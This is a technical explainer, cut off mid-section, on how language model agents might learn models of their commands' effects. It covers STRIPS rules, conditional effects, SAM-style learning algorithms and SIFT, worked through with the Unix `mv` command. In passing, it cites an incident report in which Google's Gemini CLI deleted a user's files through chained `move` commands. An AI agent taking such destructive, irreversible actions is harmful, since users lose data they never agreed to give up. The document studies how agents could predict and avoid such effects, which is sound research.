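# Can language model agents learn accurate models of their actions' effects?

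## Actions, effects and side effects in software

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, a neural network that produces text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling external services or messaging other agents. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a command line, a file editor or an interface to a company's database.

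A language model agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of tools. The model outputs either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. If the model outputs a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message.

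Bolin notes that the main product of a software agent is often the code it writes or edits, not its closing message. A tool call can also delete a file or email a customer, but the model gets back only text, which may contain little about these effects. An agent choosing between actions therefore needs a way to predict what each one will change. Checking afterwards doesn't help if the change is permanent. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of its models, Anthropic found that 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls.

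An effect model is anything that predicts what an action will change in a given situation. It may consist of written rules, program code or a neural network.

### States, observations and traces

The state of an environment is the set of all relevant facts about it, including those the agent cannot see. For an agent that tidies a folder, the state includes the name, contents and permissions of every file. The state of business software is far larger. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run their IT departments. In this environment, the state is every record in every table of the database.

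Write s for the state before an action, a for the action with all its arguments, and s′ for the state afterwards. The transition function T gives the one from the other:

s′ = T(s, a)

T is how the environment really behaves, and an effect model is an estimate of T. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which T gives a probability for each possible next state. It describes software as largely deterministic, but with heavy branching on error codes, permission checks and edge cases. The same command in the same state usually does the same thing. But an agent seldom knows the whole state, so a command can appear to behave differently when only something the agent hasn't seen has changed.

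The observation is whatever the agent receives after acting, such as terminal output, an error code or a service's reply. In the ServiceNow environment, the ordinary observation is the tool's reply, which omits any changes that background processes make in response. Gupta and colleagues also define a fuller observation, which adds a log of every database change between s and s′. Each entry gives the table, column, old value and new value. Such a list is called a state difference. One example in their paper has 88 entries across four tables.

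A trace is a recorded sequence of actions, with or without the states or observations between them. In the fullest kind, states and actions alternate, as in s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) takes traces of this kind as input. For tool calls, *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) records the state before the call, the tool, its arguments, whether the call succeeded, its output and the state afterward. Such records are hard to collect because someone must be able to read the state before and after every action. An ordinary agent log contains only the calls and their outputs.

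### The STRIPS representation

The usual way to write down what an action does comes from robot planning. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program intended to plan the movements of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements. Each action has a name with parameters, a precondition that must be true before the action can go ahead, an add list of statements that the action makes true, and a delete list of statements that it makes false or that may no longer be true.

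Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, give the modern form, in which a state is simply the set of facts that are true in it. If the preconditions of a hold in s, then

s′ = (s − Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In words: take the old set of facts, strike out the delete effects, put in the add effects, and leave everything else alone.

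The last clause was new. In an earlier system by Green, which treated planning as theorem proving, the designer had to state separately what each action did *not* affect, for instance that an object stays where it is when the robot moves. After every move, the system might then have to prove again that the object was still there. The difficulty of specifying what stays the same is called the "frame problem". Nilsson and Fikes dealt with it by having an action's description name only the relations that change, while the program assumes that all the others remain valid.

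This saves a great deal of work, but if an action changes a fact and the lists omit that change, the rule wrongly predicts that the fact stays the same, rather than treating it as unknown.

### Moving a file

Suppose an agent has to file a finished report in a folder named `archive`. It runs `mv report.txt archive`, where `mv` is the standard Unix command for moving files. Let holds(p, X) mean that there is a file at path p with contents X. A first attempt at a STRIPS action might be:

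```
mv report.txt archive
  precondition:  holds(report.txt, X), folder(archive)
  add:           holds(archive/report.txt, X)
  delete:        holds(report.txt, X)
```

This is right in the ordinary case, but it can be wrong in others. Ordinarily, the report moves from the current folder into `archive`, and the other files stay where they are. The Open Group's *mv*, the page of the POSIX standard that defines the command for Unix-like systems, describes the other cases in detail. If the last argument names an existing folder, `mv` moves the file into it. Otherwise, `mv` treats the argument as the file's new name.

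| What is at `archive` beforehand | What `mv report.txt archive` does | Printed output and exit status |
|---|---|---|
| A folder without a `report.txt` | Moves the report into the folder | Nothing, 0 |
| A folder with an older `report.txt` | Moves the report in and overwrites the older one | Nothing, 0 |
| Nothing | Renames the report to `archive` | Nothing, 0 |
| A file | Overwrites that file with the report, under the name `archive` | Nothing, 0 |

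An exit status of 0 signals success. The command asks for confirmation before overwriting only if the user has added the `-i` option, or if the target is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal. Write protection therefore doesn't trigger a prompt when a program supplies the input.

The first attempt at a rule fails in two cases. If the folder is missing, the rule's precondition is false, so under the rule the command cannot run, but it actually succeeds and does something else. If an older report exists, the fact holds(archive/report.txt, Y) remains in the predicted state because the rule's delete list does not include it. The predicted state then has one file with two different contents, which is impossible.

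Both faults have the same remedy, the conditional effect: an effect that occurs only if some further fact holds when the action is taken. Mordoch and colleagues write it as a pair, a condition and a result. Their example is a flu medicine that cures every patient but causes an allergic reaction in those with a rare blood type. With conditional effects the rule for `mv` becomes:

```
mv report.txt archive
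  precondition:  holds(report.txt, X)
  always:                            delete holds(report.txt, X)
  if folder(archive):                add    holds(archive/report.txt, X)
    and holds(archive/report.txt, Y): delete holds(archive/report.txt, Y)
  if not folder(archive):            add    holds(archive, X)
    and holds(archive, Y):           delete holds(archive, Y)
```

Even this is far from complete. If the folder `archive` doesn't exist, `mv report.txt archive` renames the file, but `mv report.txt archive/` gives an error. The Linux manual page for *mv* lists the options `-n`, which prevents overwriting, and `--backup`, which keeps a copy of any file that *mv* overwrites. A move between two file systems is a copy followed by a deletion, and an interruption may leave a partial copy behind. The Open Group's standard doesn't specify some results, such as whether hard links (second names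 for the same file) survive a move between file systems, so two systems can both follow the standard and still have different transition functions.

A side effect is a change that the task did not call for. It depends on what the user wanted, whereas a conditional effect depends on how the command works. If the user asked the agent to put the report in the archive, the loss of the older report is a side effect, but if the user asked it to replace the archived version, the same deletion is intended. An effect model can predict that the old file will be deleted, but the agent also needs to know the task to judge whether that is acceptable.

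### Three sources of a wrong prediction

Suppose the agent predicts that `mv` will move the report into the `archive` folder, but the report doesn't end up there. The agent may have been wrong about the current state. For example, it may have tried to create the folder earlier and not noticed that the attempt failed. Its prediction would then be wrong even if its rule for `mv` were perfect. The agent could catch this kind of mistake by checking the current state first, for example with `ls`.

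An agent can also mispredict an effect because it has a wrong rule for what a command does. For example, it may know that an older `report.txt` is in the folder but expect `mv` to fail or prompt for confirmation instead of overwriting it. Inspecting the folder won't correct this mistake. The agent has to read the documentation or try the command somewhere harmless.

Finally, an agent may know the state and the rules but fail to apply several rules in sequence. Suppose `archive` does not exist, and the agent runs `mv a.txt archive` and then `mv b.txt archive`. The first command renames `a.txt` to `archive`, and the second overwrites that file, destroying the original contents of `a.txt`. To predict this loss, the agent must apply the rule for the second command to the state left by the first, not to the starting state. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses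 “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes a loss of this type with the Windows `move` command.

One action can also set off a chain of changes when software reacts to its own changes. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee who already has three, and sees only that the assignment succeeded. A background rule then lowers the employee's security clearance by one level, which triggers another rule that takes away any equipment the employee is no longer cleared to have.

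An experimenter can tell these sources apart by giving the agent information one piece at a time. If a correct description of the state fixes the prediction, the agent's belief about the state was at fault. If the agent also needs a correct statement of the rules, its knowledge of the rules was at fault. Errors that remain after both suggest a problem in the chain. Gupta and colleagues similarly sort the failures in their tests into gaps of representation, dynamics and causal reasoning. The match is loose, because their representation gap is largely a confusion between a person's name and the database's identifier for that person.

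### Implicit and explicit models

A language model trained on many manuals and terminal sessions can often predict correctly what `mv report.txt archive` will do. It then has a kind of effect model, but an implicit one, spread over the network's weights. The rule with conditional effects above is an explicit model, and so is a short program that takes a description of a folder and a command and returns the new description.

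A person can read an explicit rule, notice that the overwriting case is missing and add a line. Chu and colleagues' main argument for using symbolic models in systems that must revise their own picture of the world is that the governing principles can be inspected and modified, whereas a network encodes them only through its architecture and training. Jansen and colleagues raise the further objection that neural action models are not "lifted". A lifted rule contains variables, so one rule for `mv` covers every file and folder, including those not yet created.

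However, an explicit model can only describe facts for which it has a vocabulary. The contracts of Babu and Iyer, which list what each tool requires and produces, rely on a fixed list of state variables. Their software first translates synonyms into the terms on the list, then checks that each contract uses only variables from it. Somebody has to write that list, and a fact missing from it, such as the hard links, cannot appear among the effects. An implicit model takes in raw text and so isn't limited to a fixed list, but it gives no indication of where its coverage ends. The two approaches can also be combined by having a language model write the explicit model's rules or program.

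### Scoring a prediction

An effect model predicts a set of changes, so a natural test is to compare that set with the actual change in state. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happen. Recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. The overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of changes that were both predicted and happened, divided by the number that were predicted, happened, or both. Every false alarm or omission lowers the score.

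If `archive` contains an older report with contents Y, `mv` changes three facts. We can compare the prediction of the simple STRIPS rule given at the start with that of an agent that wrongly believes `mv` backs up whatever it overwrites.

| Change | Real | Simple rule | Backup rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` no longer holds X | yes | yes | yes |
| `archive/report.txt` now holds X | yes | yes | yes |
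| `archive/report.txt` no longer holds Y | yes | no | yes |
| A backup file now holds Y | no | no | yes |
| **Precision** | | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Recall** | | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| **Overlap score** | | 2/3 = 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The backup rule has the better overlap score, but its single error is the dangerous one, because an agent that wrongly expects a backup has no reason to hesitate. All three measures count every change equally, regardless of the stakes.

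The scores also depend on how a benchmark records changes. Gupta and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all match. In that form, the two real changes in the file example are that `report.txt` goes from X to nothing and `archive/report.txt` goes from Y to X. The simple rule gets the first right but predicts that the second path goes from nothing to X, which does not match. The real and predicted changes now have one in common out of three distinct changes, so the overlap score for the same prediction drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Scores from two benchmarks are therefore not comparable unless both record changes in the same way.

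Babu and Iyer also apply precision and recall to preconditions. A superfluous precondition makes a tool unavailable when it would have worked, while a missing one makes the tool available too early.

None of these measures uses the agent's observations. If the test had been to predict the terminal's response, both rules would have passed, because `mv` prints nothing and returns 0 whether or not it destroys a file. The simple rule would have passed despite failing to predict that a file is destroyed, which can be detected only by comparing the folder before and after the command.

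## Learning effects from traces when every state is visible

When a trace records the complete state before and after every action, a program can work out much of each action's rule by elimination. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, designed such a method for agents for which a single failed action is unacceptable, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. Such agents cannot learn by trial and error, so they must rely on traces of plans that someone else has carried out successfully.

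In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) extended the method to rules with variables and called the result Safe Action Model (SAM) learning. They call a model "safe" if it allows an action only in states where the action is possible, and then predicts the next state exactly. "Conservative" is a better name, because a safe model can still allow harmful actions, such as a command that it correctly predicts will erase a disk.

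### Three rules of elimination

The method works with literals, which are facts or their negations. A state contains one of the two for every fact. Deleting a fact is the same as making its negation true, so one list of effects is enough. As before, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and here the action is always successful.

- A literal that is not in s cannot be a precondition, because the action went ahead without it.
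- A literal that is not in s′ cannot be an effect, because an effect always holds afterwards.
- A literal that is in s′ but not in s must be an effect, because nothing else could have changed it.

Taken over all the recorded uses of an action a, these rules put bounds on its preconditions and effects:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ ∖ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

An action's real preconditions could be all, some or none of the literals that were true before it every time. Its real effects include every observed change, and may also include other literals that were true afterwards every time. SAM learning chooses the longest possible list of preconditions and the shortest possible list of effects. It starts with every literal as a precondition and no effects, then goes through the traces, removing any precondition that was false before the action and adding each observed change as an effect.

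### Three moves of a file

The next example is again `mv`, in the form `mv f d`, where f is a file and d is a folder. The vocabulary has five facts: here(f) means the current folder contains f; in(f, d) means d contains a file with f's name; folder(d) means d is an existing folder; empty(d) means d is empty; and older(f) means an older version of f exists in some folder. For simplicity, no file in this example has more than one older version. Three traces show the following changes.

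| Fact | `mv report.txt archive` | `mv notes.txt archive` | `mv plan.txt sent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| here(f) | true → false | true → false | true → false |
| in(f, d) | false → true | false → true | false → true |
| folder(d) | true → true | true → true | true → true |
| empty(d) | true → false | false → false | true → false |
| older(f) | false → false | false → false | true → true |

At the start all ten literals are preconditions, including contradictory pairs such as here(f) and not here(f), so the model permits nothing. Moving `report.txt` eliminates the five literals that were false beforehand and reveals three effects. When `notes.txt` follows, the archive is no longer empty, so empty(d) goes too. Finally, `plan.txt` has an older version in a folder named `drafts`, which eliminates the precondition that no older version exists. The result is:

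```
mv f d
  precondition:  here(f), folder(d), not in(f, d)
  effects:       not here(f), in(f, d), not empty(d)
```

The precondition "not in(f, d)" means that the destination is free. The real `mv` has no such precondition and overwrites an existing file. The destination was free in all three traces, so they provide no evidence about what happens otherwise, and the program keeps the precondition. The learned model therefore doesn't permit `mv` when it would overwrite a file or, for the same reason, when the folder is missing. The model avoids errors in both cases because it makes no predictions about them.

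The traces of `plan.txt` and `report.txt` involve different files and folders, but both refine the same rule because the program replaces each object with the argument it fills, so that in(report.txt, archive) becomes in(f, d). Stern and Juba's original algorithm lacked this step and learned separate rules for every combination of objects. Juba and colleagues compare the two on a delivery problem with one truck, one package and three locations. Three short traces are enough to learn the rules with variables, while the original algorithm needs at least ten observed actions, one for each combination of action and objects.

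The replacement is ambiguous if one object fills two arguments. Suppose the call `merge(acct7, acct7)` locks `acct7`. The trace doesn't show whether merging locks its first account, its second or both. The basic algorithm assumes this never happens. An extended version splits the action into variants, each usable only where its effects are certain, but the number of variants can grow exponentially.

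### Why every plan works

SAM learning guarantees that any plan made with the learned model also works in reality. The learned preconditions include all the real ones, because the algorithm removes a literal only after the action has succeeded without it. So every action the model permits is possible. Every learned effect is also real, because it occurred in a trace.

The list can still be missing real effects. A missing effect held after every recorded use of the action but never appeared as a change, so it must have been true beforehand every time. The algorithm therefore kept it as a precondition. Leaving it out of the effects makes no difference, because the model permits the action only where it is already true. For example, the literal folder(d) is true after every `mv`, so the traces don't rule out that `mv` creates the folder. This ambiguity doesn't affect the model's predictions,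 because the model permits `mv` only where the folder already exists.

This guarantee holds for any number of traces. With none, the model permits no actions and is trivially conservative. Juba and colleagues also prove that no other conservative model consistent with the same traces permits more, so even a better algorithm would need more data or stronger assumptions to learn a model that covers overwriting.

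### A missing fact

The proof assumes that the vocabulary contains every fact that matters. Suppose the recording software doesn't list the files inside destination folders, so in(f, d) drops out. The same three traces now give:

```
mv f d
  precondition:  here(f), folder(d)
  effects:       not here(f), not empty(d)
```

Nothing in the traces contradicts this rule. Now the agent writes a new `report.txt`, and the only older version is in the archive. The model permits `mv report.txt archive` and predicts that the older version will still exist afterwards, but `mv` silently overwrites it. Without that one fact, the model mispredicts a case that it previously did not permit.

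A program can sometimes detect that its vocabulary is inadequate. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) keep track of all the rules that agree with the traces so far. If none is left, either the traces contain errors or no rule of the assumed form is correct. A trace of the overwriting command would leave no rules here, because `mv` makes older(f) false in that trace but leaves it true in the trace of `plan.txt`, and no unconditional rule fits both. But the check detects the problem only once the traces include a loss. Juba and colleagues' algorithm would miss the problem even then, because it never checks that a learned effect holds after every trace, which it wouldn't need to do if the assumptions were true. It would add "not older(f)" to the effects and predict a loss every time.

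### How many traces are enough

A conservative model may fail to solve a task that is really solvable. Juba and colleagues limit how often this happens, on the assumption that the training traces and the new tasks come from the same probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model leaves at most a fraction ε of new solvable tasks without a plan, provided that the number of traces m satisfies

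m ≥ (1/ε) (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ))

Here N, a measure of the model's size, is the number of ways to attach the facts in the vocabulary to the arguments of the actions. In the `mv` example N is 5, and setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives 280 traces. The number of traces required grows linearly with N and doesn't depend on how many files or folders exist.

In the proof, a model is too strict if it would block a step in more than a fraction ε of traces from the distribution. The algorithm can return a given model of this kind only if that model blocks no step in any of the m recorded traces, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). Each of the N facts can appear in the preconditions as it is, negated or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are at most 3^(2N) models. The chance that the algorithm returns a model that is too strict is therefore at most 3^(2N) · e^(−εm), and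 the formula for m makes this no larger than δ.

In practice the algorithm needed far less. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and parking cars. It recovered the exact model from one trace in eleven of them and from two traces in the parking problem, where the largest version took 72 observed actions. These are simulated puzzles with known rules, perfect recordings and suitable vocabularies, so the results are weak evidence of how many traces a real command line would require.

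Even with a small ε, a "no plan" answer can be unreliable. Suppose that 90% of tasks are solvable and ε is 5%. The model yields no plan for the 10% of tasks that are unsolvable, and also for solvable tasks that make up as much as 4.5% of the total. A formula from Stern and Juba implies that almost a third of the "no plan" answers may be wrong.

### Too strict or too permissive

Aineto and Scala treat the conservative model as the most pessimistic of all the models that agree with the traces. They also construct the most optimistic one, which permits an action wherever any of those models would. A plan made with the optimistic model may fail in reality, but if it yields no plan for a goal, no plan exists. Planning researchers call such a model complete. They call the pessimistic model sound, because any plan made with it will work.

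Failed actions refine only the optimistic model. Suppose the agent runs `mv` on a file that doesn't exist, and the destination is an existing folder with no file of that name. The command fails, so at least one real precondition was false. Of the three candidates left after the successful traces, only here(f) was false, so it must be a real precondition. The optimistic model now requires just here(f), while the conservative model still requires all three. The two models disagree exactly when the name is taken or the folder is missing. An agent could ask a person about those cases or try them somewhere harmless.

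In this example the optimistic model's precondition is correct, because `mv` does execute in those situations. But the model still predicts the wrong effects, because the real rule has conditional effects, which neither model can express.

### Which assumptions software breaks

Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. Software meets some of them better than others.

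| Assumption | Does software meet it? | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The traces record every fact correctly | A test database or sandbox can; ordinary agent logs do not | One false reading can remove a real precondition for good |
| The vocabulary contains every fact that matters | Often not, and nobody can easily check | Silent errors, as with the overwritten report |
| The same action in the same state has the same effect | Mostly, apart from network failures and other programs running at the same time | The learned rules can be wrong |
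| An action always changes the same facts, all of them about its arguments | Often not: overwriting, wildcards, background rules | The learned rules can be wrong |
| New tasks resemble the training tasks | Not after a change of user or project | The model solves fewer tasks but still predicts correctly |

Recording errors are especially damaging because elimination is permanent. If a snapshot is taken just after the file has left the current folder, the program concludes that `mv` doesn't need the file to be there. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) makes the same criticism of elimination methods in general, that one noisy observation can make them discard the true rule.

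Juba and colleagues believe their method could tolerate random errors at a known rate, though the model would then be conservative only with high probability. They see no way to tolerate errors when the rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the environment is also random. A real precondition that the recorder sometimes misreads would then look the same as a fact that merely tends to accompany it.

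### Conditional effects

Mordoch and colleagues drop the assumption that an action always has the same effects. For each possible effect, their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, keeps a list of conditions that might cause it. Each condition is a combination of at most n literals, and a person must choose n in advance. If the effect doesn't hold after an action, the algorithm eliminates every condition that held before the action. If the effect became true, it eliminates every condition that didn't hold before the action. This second step is valid only if each effect has a single condition.

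With n = 1, Conditional-SAM uses the traces to narrow down what could cause the effect "not older(f)", the loss of an older version. The traces of `report.txt` and `notes.txt` don't help, because neither file had an older version. The older version of `plan.txt` survived a move into an empty folder where the name was free, so neither the empty folder nor the free name causes the loss. The cause might still be that the name is taken, or just that the folder isn't empty. Conditional-SAM therefore prohibits moving any file with an older version into a non-empty folder, while plain SAM learning permits this after the same three traces.

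In a fourth trace, the agent writes a new `report.txt` and moves it into the archive, destroying the version from the first trace. Both explanations still fit, because the archive already had a file with that name and wasn't empty. In a fifth trace, the agent moves `budget.txt`, which has an older version in `drafts`, into the non-empty archive. The older version survives, which rules out the non-empty folder as the cause. The learned rule is now "if in(f, d), then not older(f)". The model allows overwriting and correctly predicts that the older version will be lost.

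This flexibility costs a great deal of data. For |F| facts and |A| actions, Mordoch and colleagues prove that the following number of traces is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε) (ln 3 · |F||A| + 2 ln 2 · |F||A| · (2e|F|/n)^n + ln(1/δ))

For the `mv` example, with five facts, one action, and ε and δ still at 0.05, this gives about 3,900 traces for conditions of one literal, 26,000 for two and 103,000 for three, compared with 280 for plain SAM learning. Mordoch and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that always returns a conservative model needs a number of traces that grows exponentially with n. A harmful effect could depend on any combination of n facts that the traces don't cover, so a conservative model has to prohibit the action whenever such a combination holds.

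Tests of Conditional-SAM covered six planning problems, with a limit of 60 seconds for making each plan. Planning programs using the learned models solved every test task in three of the problems. In a fourth, CityCar, they solved only 25%, although the learned model permitted actions in 99% of the states where the real rules do. The learned preconditions were nearly right but so complicated that the programs ran out of time. More traces made the CityCar results worse because they added an action with complex effects to the model. In the problem with the longest conditions, which had three literals, the programs solved none of the test tasks.

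Conditional-SAM can also learn effects on objects that are not among an action's arguments. For example, when an elevator stops at a floor, every passenger going to that floor gets off. Commands with wildcards, such as `rm *.txt`, have effects of this kind. A person must specify how many extra variables a rule may use.

Jewett and colleagues give up the guarantee to gain speed and tolerance of noise. Their algorithm, OHCAM, scores each candidate rule, with a penalty for every wrong prediction and for every literal in its condition. A wrong prediction makes a rule less probable but doesn't eliminate it. The search starts with the simplest rules and adds literals only where that could improve the score. On six planning problems, OHCAM's models solved substantially more tasks than those of earlier methods, even with noisy observations. But because OHCAM prefers simple rules, the best-scoring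 rule after the first three `mv` traces would be that `mv` never affects older versions. The model would then mispredict the overwriting case until the agent encountered a loss. OHCAM chooses its own experiments, so it may encounter one sooner, but if the agent experiments on real data, a file would be lost.

### Numbers

Many facts about software are quantities, such as file sizes, account balances and quotas. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, an algorithm for learning action models that include such quantities. It assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities and that each new value is a linear function of the old ones.

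Suppose an agent copies files to a disk, which works only if the file is no larger than the free space. It has succeeded with a 1 GB file and 4 GB free, a 2 GB file and 10 GB free, and a 5 GB file and 20 GB free. N-SAM treats these cases as points on a plane and permits everything inside the triangle they form. This is safe because linear inequalities enclose a region without dents or holes, so if the three corners are possible, everything between them is too. The model permits copying a 3 GB file when 12 GB are free, but not a 1 GB file when 500 GB are free, because that point lies outside the triangle. N-SAM learns effects by linear regression, and the same three cases are enough to recover the exact rule that copying a file reduces the free space by the file's size.

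With n numbers, N-SAM needs at least n + 1 suitably varied observations of an action before it permits that action in any state. An improved version, N-SAM\*, permits an action after a single observation, but at first only in states with the same numbers as the one observed. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no conservative learner can permit more than N-SAM\* does from the same traces.

Some numeric preconditions can't be learned reliably by any conservative learner. An example is the requirement that one quantity not exceed another, as when a file must fit on a disk. If the successful cases lie along a curve, a straight line can separate each new case from all the earlier ones. Because the learner doesn't know the inequality in advance, a conservative model has to exclude the new case. No number of examples then guarantees that the model will permit most future cases. Fixed limits on single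 quantities, such as a maximum file size, don't have this problem.

Computing the permitted region also becomes harder as the number of quantities grows. Mordoch and colleagues used software that handles at most eight dimensions. Rules that multiply quantities need an extra dimension for each product, which raised the count from 9 to 54 in one test problem. In two problems, the researchers had to specify which quantities and products the algorithm should consider.

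Their experiments also show that a conservative model can be unhelpful. In a problem based on the game Minecraft, the agent's goal was to obtain a pogo stick. It never had one when it acted, so "does not have a pogo stick" remained a precondition of every action. Traces of completed office tasks could produce the same fault, with "the task is unfinished" as a precondition of every action.

Mordoch and colleagues compared both versions of N-SAM with PlanMiner, a learner that offers no guarantee. In a warehouse problem, the N-SAM models permitted actions in at most 36% of the states where they were possible, while PlanMiner's model permitted them in all of those states after two traces. In a farming problem, PlanMiner's model permitted actions in 90% of the states where they were possible, but 43% of the cases it permitted were impossible. In an air travel problem, PlanMiner's model wrongly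 had refuelling add a full tank to the fuel already there, instead of setting the level to full.

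## Learning effects when states or arguments are hidden

An ordinary agent log lists the commands, whether each one succeeded and some of the output, but not the full states that SAM learning needs. However, one command's success can limit which commands can succeed after it. On a Unix system, `mkdir drafts` creates a folder and fails if `drafts` already exists. If it succeeds twice in the same place, something must have removed the folder in between. A program with no built-in description of `mkdir` can search for such patterns and infer the hidden facts behind them.

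*ARMS* (2005) describes an early program that receives the start state, goal and actions of each plan, and does not need any of the states in between. *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT* (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) treats the task as a search for the rules that satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible. A person still has to specify which kinds of facts can describe a state.

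*Acquisition of Object-Centred Domain Models from Planning Examples* (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2009) presents LOCM, a program that learns actions' effects from only the actions and the objects they name. It assumes that every object is always in one of a few conditions and that actions move it between them. If someone opens a toolbox and then fetches a wrench from it, the toolbox's condition after opening must be the one that allows fetching. By merging such conditions, LOCM infers that a toolbox is either open or closed. In one of three test problems, however, it failed to distinguish trucks with a driver from trucks without one.

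*STRIPS Action Discovery* (Suárez-Hernández, Segovia-Aguas and colleagues, 2020) uses only start and goal states, without any actions. Its program constructs actions that could lead from the start state to the goal. These may be nothing like the real actions, so an agent can't use them to predict what a particular command will do.

### Testing a hypothetical fact

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) gives a four-action example that LOCM cannot learn, and replaces LOCM's rules of thumb with an exact test. Its program, SIFT, generates guesses that each pair a possible hidden fact with a list of the actions that change it.

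Suppose a document service has three calls: open(f), write(f) and close(f). It refuses to open a file that is already open, and to write to or close a file that isn't. SIFT doesn't know this. It has only a log of successful calls:

open(a), write(a), write(a), close(a), open(a), open(b), close(a), close(b)

The test assumes that an action always changes a given fact in the same direction and never sets a fact to the value it already has. Successive changes to the same fact must therefore go in opposite directions. For example, one guess is that each file f has a fact p(f) that only open and close change. SIFT ignores all other calls, which leaves open, close, open, close for file a. If open makes p(a) true, close must make it false, and this fits the whole log. Another guess is that only open changes the fact. The remaining calls would then be open, open, and the second would have to reverse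 the first. An action can't change the same fact in both directions, so SIFT rejects this guess.

| Calls that might change the fact | What remains of the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| open and close, for each file | a: open, close, open, close; b: open, close | Survives |
| open, for each file | a: open, open; b: open | Rejected |
| write, for each file | a: write, write | Rejected |
| open, write and close, for each file | a: open, write, write, … | Rejected |
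| open and close, for the whole service | open, close, open, open, close, close | Rejected |

The last guess would be a single lock on the whole service, and it fails only because two files in the log are open at the same time. Three calls give seven possible lists for a fact about each file and seven for a fact about the whole service, and only one of these fourteen guesses fits the log.

SIFT can now work out the value of p(f) throughout the log. As in SAM learning, it keeps as preconditions whatever held every time an action ran:

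```
open f    precondition: not p(f)   effect: p(f)
write f   precondition: p(f)       effect: none
close f   precondition: p(f)       effect: not p(f)
```

A person can read p(f) as "f is open". SIFT might learn the opposite sign, so that p(f) means "f is closed", but the model would allow the same sequences.

In this model, `write` has no effects. It actually changes the file's contents, but the contents never determine which calls the service accepts. A learner can infer a fact from action sequences only if some action's success depends on it, so it can't learn about many harmful side effects this way. For example, when `mv` overwrites an older report, a file with the same name still exists, and every command that worked on the old file works on the new one. The learner couldn't detect the loss from a log of successful commands, however long.

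### Why the test works

In general, a guess specifies both the actions and which of their arguments the fact is about. Gösgens and colleagues call this combination an action pattern. For `mv f d`, one pattern represents a change to a fact about the file `f`, and another represents a change to a fact that links the file to the folder `d`.

A real fact passes the test on every log, because its changes always alternate. Gösgens and colleagues also prove that every false guess conflicts with some finite set of logs. Since the number of possible guesses is finite, some finite set of logs eliminates all the false ones. The remaining facts give a model that permits exactly the same action sequences as the real rules. Some may be redundant, such as the fact that two blocks are touching, regardless of which is on top.

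The proof needs extended traces, which also record when two moments have the same state. If two traces start from the same state, the first change to a given fact must go in the same direction in both. Developers can produce such traces by restoring a sandbox to a saved snapshot and trying different commands from there.

Unlike the bound for SAM learning, the proof doesn't give the number of traces required. Gösgens and colleagues suspect that no general procedure can determine whether a set of traces is sufficient. If there are too few, some false guesses aren't ruled out, and they make the model inaccurate. In a delivery problem, models learned from a single trace passed 36% of the checks, while models learned from four passed all of them.

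Checking one guess takes time proportional to the length of the log, but there can be many guesses. A small problem about a robot with grippers has 16,383 guesses about facts linking two objects. SIFT reduces these to 12 by inferring object types from the log. For example, if no object appears as both a ball and a room, SIFT treats balls and rooms as separate types.

Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 standard planning problems. For 12 of them, SIFT learned a correct model from just five random traces of 25 to 800 actions each. It also handled complete maps of a problem's states, the largest with 648,648 transitions. SIFT failed on Grid, where a robot unlocks doors, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes. Even with traces of 10,000 actions, the learned models passed 0% of the checks for Grid and 4% for Sokoban. Random moves soon led to dead ends, such as a box stuck in a corner. When the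 researchers added actions for locking doors again and pulling boxes, SIFT learned both problems.

Software has dead ends too, because an agent that tries random commands in a sandbox may soon delete the files that most other commands depend on. Snapshots would help here as well, since SIFT learned Grid and Sokoban correctly from extended traces.

### Objects that commands don't name

SIFT requires every action to name all the objects it affects, which many commands don't do. For example, `mkdir drafts` creates a folder inside the current folder, but doesn't name the current folder. Consider this log, in which `cd` changes the current folder and `rmdir` removes an empty one:

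cd /work, mkdir drafts, cd /archive, mkdir drafts, rmdir drafts, cd /work, rmdir drafts

SIFT would reject the guess that `mkdir` and `rmdir` change whether `drafts` exists, because `mkdir` succeeds twice in a row. The second `mkdir` succeeds because it creates another folder called `drafts` in a different place.

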